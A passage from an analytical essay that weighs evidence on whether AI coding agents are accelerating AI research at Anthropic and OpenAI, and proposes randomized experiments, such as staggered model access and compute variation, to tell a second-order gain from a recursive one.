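| Compute spent on coding agents | Use of AI | The company buys more attempts from equally good agents |
| Staff surveys | How much faster people feel | People misjudge the time saved |
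| Speed-up of a fixed training program | Improvement from the same starting code | People built the better improver without AI's help |

Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Tom's Hardware. That share could rise to 100% without any change in the quality or amount of research. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

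Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast. The same work would then take 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the original time, so the researcher would be 1.8 times as fast. This calculation ignores experiments that become worthwhile only because coding is faster. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each would have taken a day or two to implement. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that eight times as much code implies more than twice the research output per person, if the new code is as useful and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

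OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports on research tasks that agents complete unaided. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its hardest and vaguest coding tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These first-order gains make a second-order gain plausible when the tasks are part of developing the next model, but finishing more tasks doesn't help if the bottleneck is elsewhere. A rise in a combined measure, such as OpenAI's self-improvement index, would establish a second-order gain only if the measure compared successive models from a matched start.

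One of Anthropic's tests comes close to this. The company asks each new model to make the same kind of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If the starting code and the budget were the same, this is a large second-order gain at one narrow task. It would be a recursive gain only if earlier models helped make Mythos Preview better at the task, and the test has no control for that. AI can also do very well at speeding up code without removing other bottlenecks.

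Staff surveys give the largest numbers and are the hardest to interpret. Brinsa describes informal Slack polls from October 2026 in which Anthropic's staff answered, on average, that the company's best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The feedback model also requires roughly a 12-fold increase over 16 ECI points, but the match is coincidental. The poll asked how fast people felt at their own work, which is a poor measure of how quickly the company makes progress, and the October model was probably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

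Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much such claims require when taken literally. A fourfold speed-up would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff work four times faster without AI, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. The author thinks Claude was very unlikely to be that useful.

### Two readings of the same acceleration

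On one reading, AI is now the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress, and the loop is getting stronger. The unreleased models stayed on the faster trend, training compute can't explain it, and researchers describe trying many ideas they would once have skipped. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR describes AI mostly as a help to human researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them, although staff described "signs of life".

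On the other reading, Anthropic adopted a better training method and has progressed at a faster but steady pace since. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled, in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's progress shows one similar speedup about a year later, which may have had the same cause. If coding agents were responsible, one might expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up a second time.

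The unreleased models don't help much against this objection, because they count against a single jump in capability followed by a return to the old pace, while nostalgebraist proposes a lasting change of pace with a different cause. A more informative test would be whether the pace keeps rising. A better training method would raise it once, but a strengthening loop should keep raising it as the models improve, unless research gets harder just as quickly.

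The two readings are partly compatible, because a new training method could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it. I think that combination best fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

 

### Experiments that would separate the readings

A company could test its own loop by withholding newer models from some of its research teams. For two months, those teams would use a model from before the acceleration but keep their current training methods, staff and compute. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, they should slow from 2.0 to about 1.2 times the old pace, a fall of 40%. If AI accounts for less than half of the increase, they should slow by less than 25%. If a better training method explains nearly all of it, they should hardly slow down.

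The outcome should be something that other staff can check, such as how much less computation it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. Lines of code and researchers' impressions would have the same problems as the other indicators. The company would also have to assign the teams at random, since enthusiastic users of AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Persuading people to take part may be difficult. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which software developers had to do some of their work without AI. More and more developers declined to join because they didn't want to give it up, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. Some of those who did join ran several agents at once, which made the records of time spent on each task unreliable. An employer could assign whole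 teams to work with or without AI, but a team that has organized its work around agents may do worse without them than if it had never used them.

Staggered access avoids most of this. When a new model is ready, randomly chosen teams get it first and the rest keep the previous one for a few weeks, so nobody loses a tool they already have. If the new model scores 2 ECI points higher and its teams make 20% more progress on the same compute, the return is about 10% per point, which the company could compare with the 15% threshold. Repeating this with each release would show whether the return is rising.

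However, successive models differ less than old and new ones, so the effects are smaller. Suppose the standard deviation of the teams' results is half their average. Detecting a 15% difference would then take about 180 teams in each group, and detecting a 30% difference about 45, by the approximation used for the ignition test. Few companies have that many comparable teams. Switching each team between models several times would reduce the number of teams needed, but teams that share code would still pass some of the benefit to one another.

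To settle the dispute over R&D compute, a company could vary the model and the compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing the labour and experimental compute that teams receive, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. The table shows the progress that Greenblatt's equation predicts if a new model makes labour 1.5 times as effective.

| | Normal R&D compute | Double R&D compute |
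|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| New model | 1.25 | 1.71 |

If compute is a tighter bottleneck than the equation assumes, the new model will add less than 25% on the normal budget and more when compute doubles. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper version, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

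All these experiments test for a second-order gain. To test for a recursive gain, a company would have to remove the older model's contribution to the newer model. Two teams could each develop a small model from the same code and budget, one with AI's help and one without. Other researchers would then use the two models on identical research problems. If they made more progress with the model that AI helped to develop, the older model's help would have produced a model that is better at improving AI. Only small models are affordable for this experiment, but the results may not hold for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, so a small-scale experiment could miss much of the effect.
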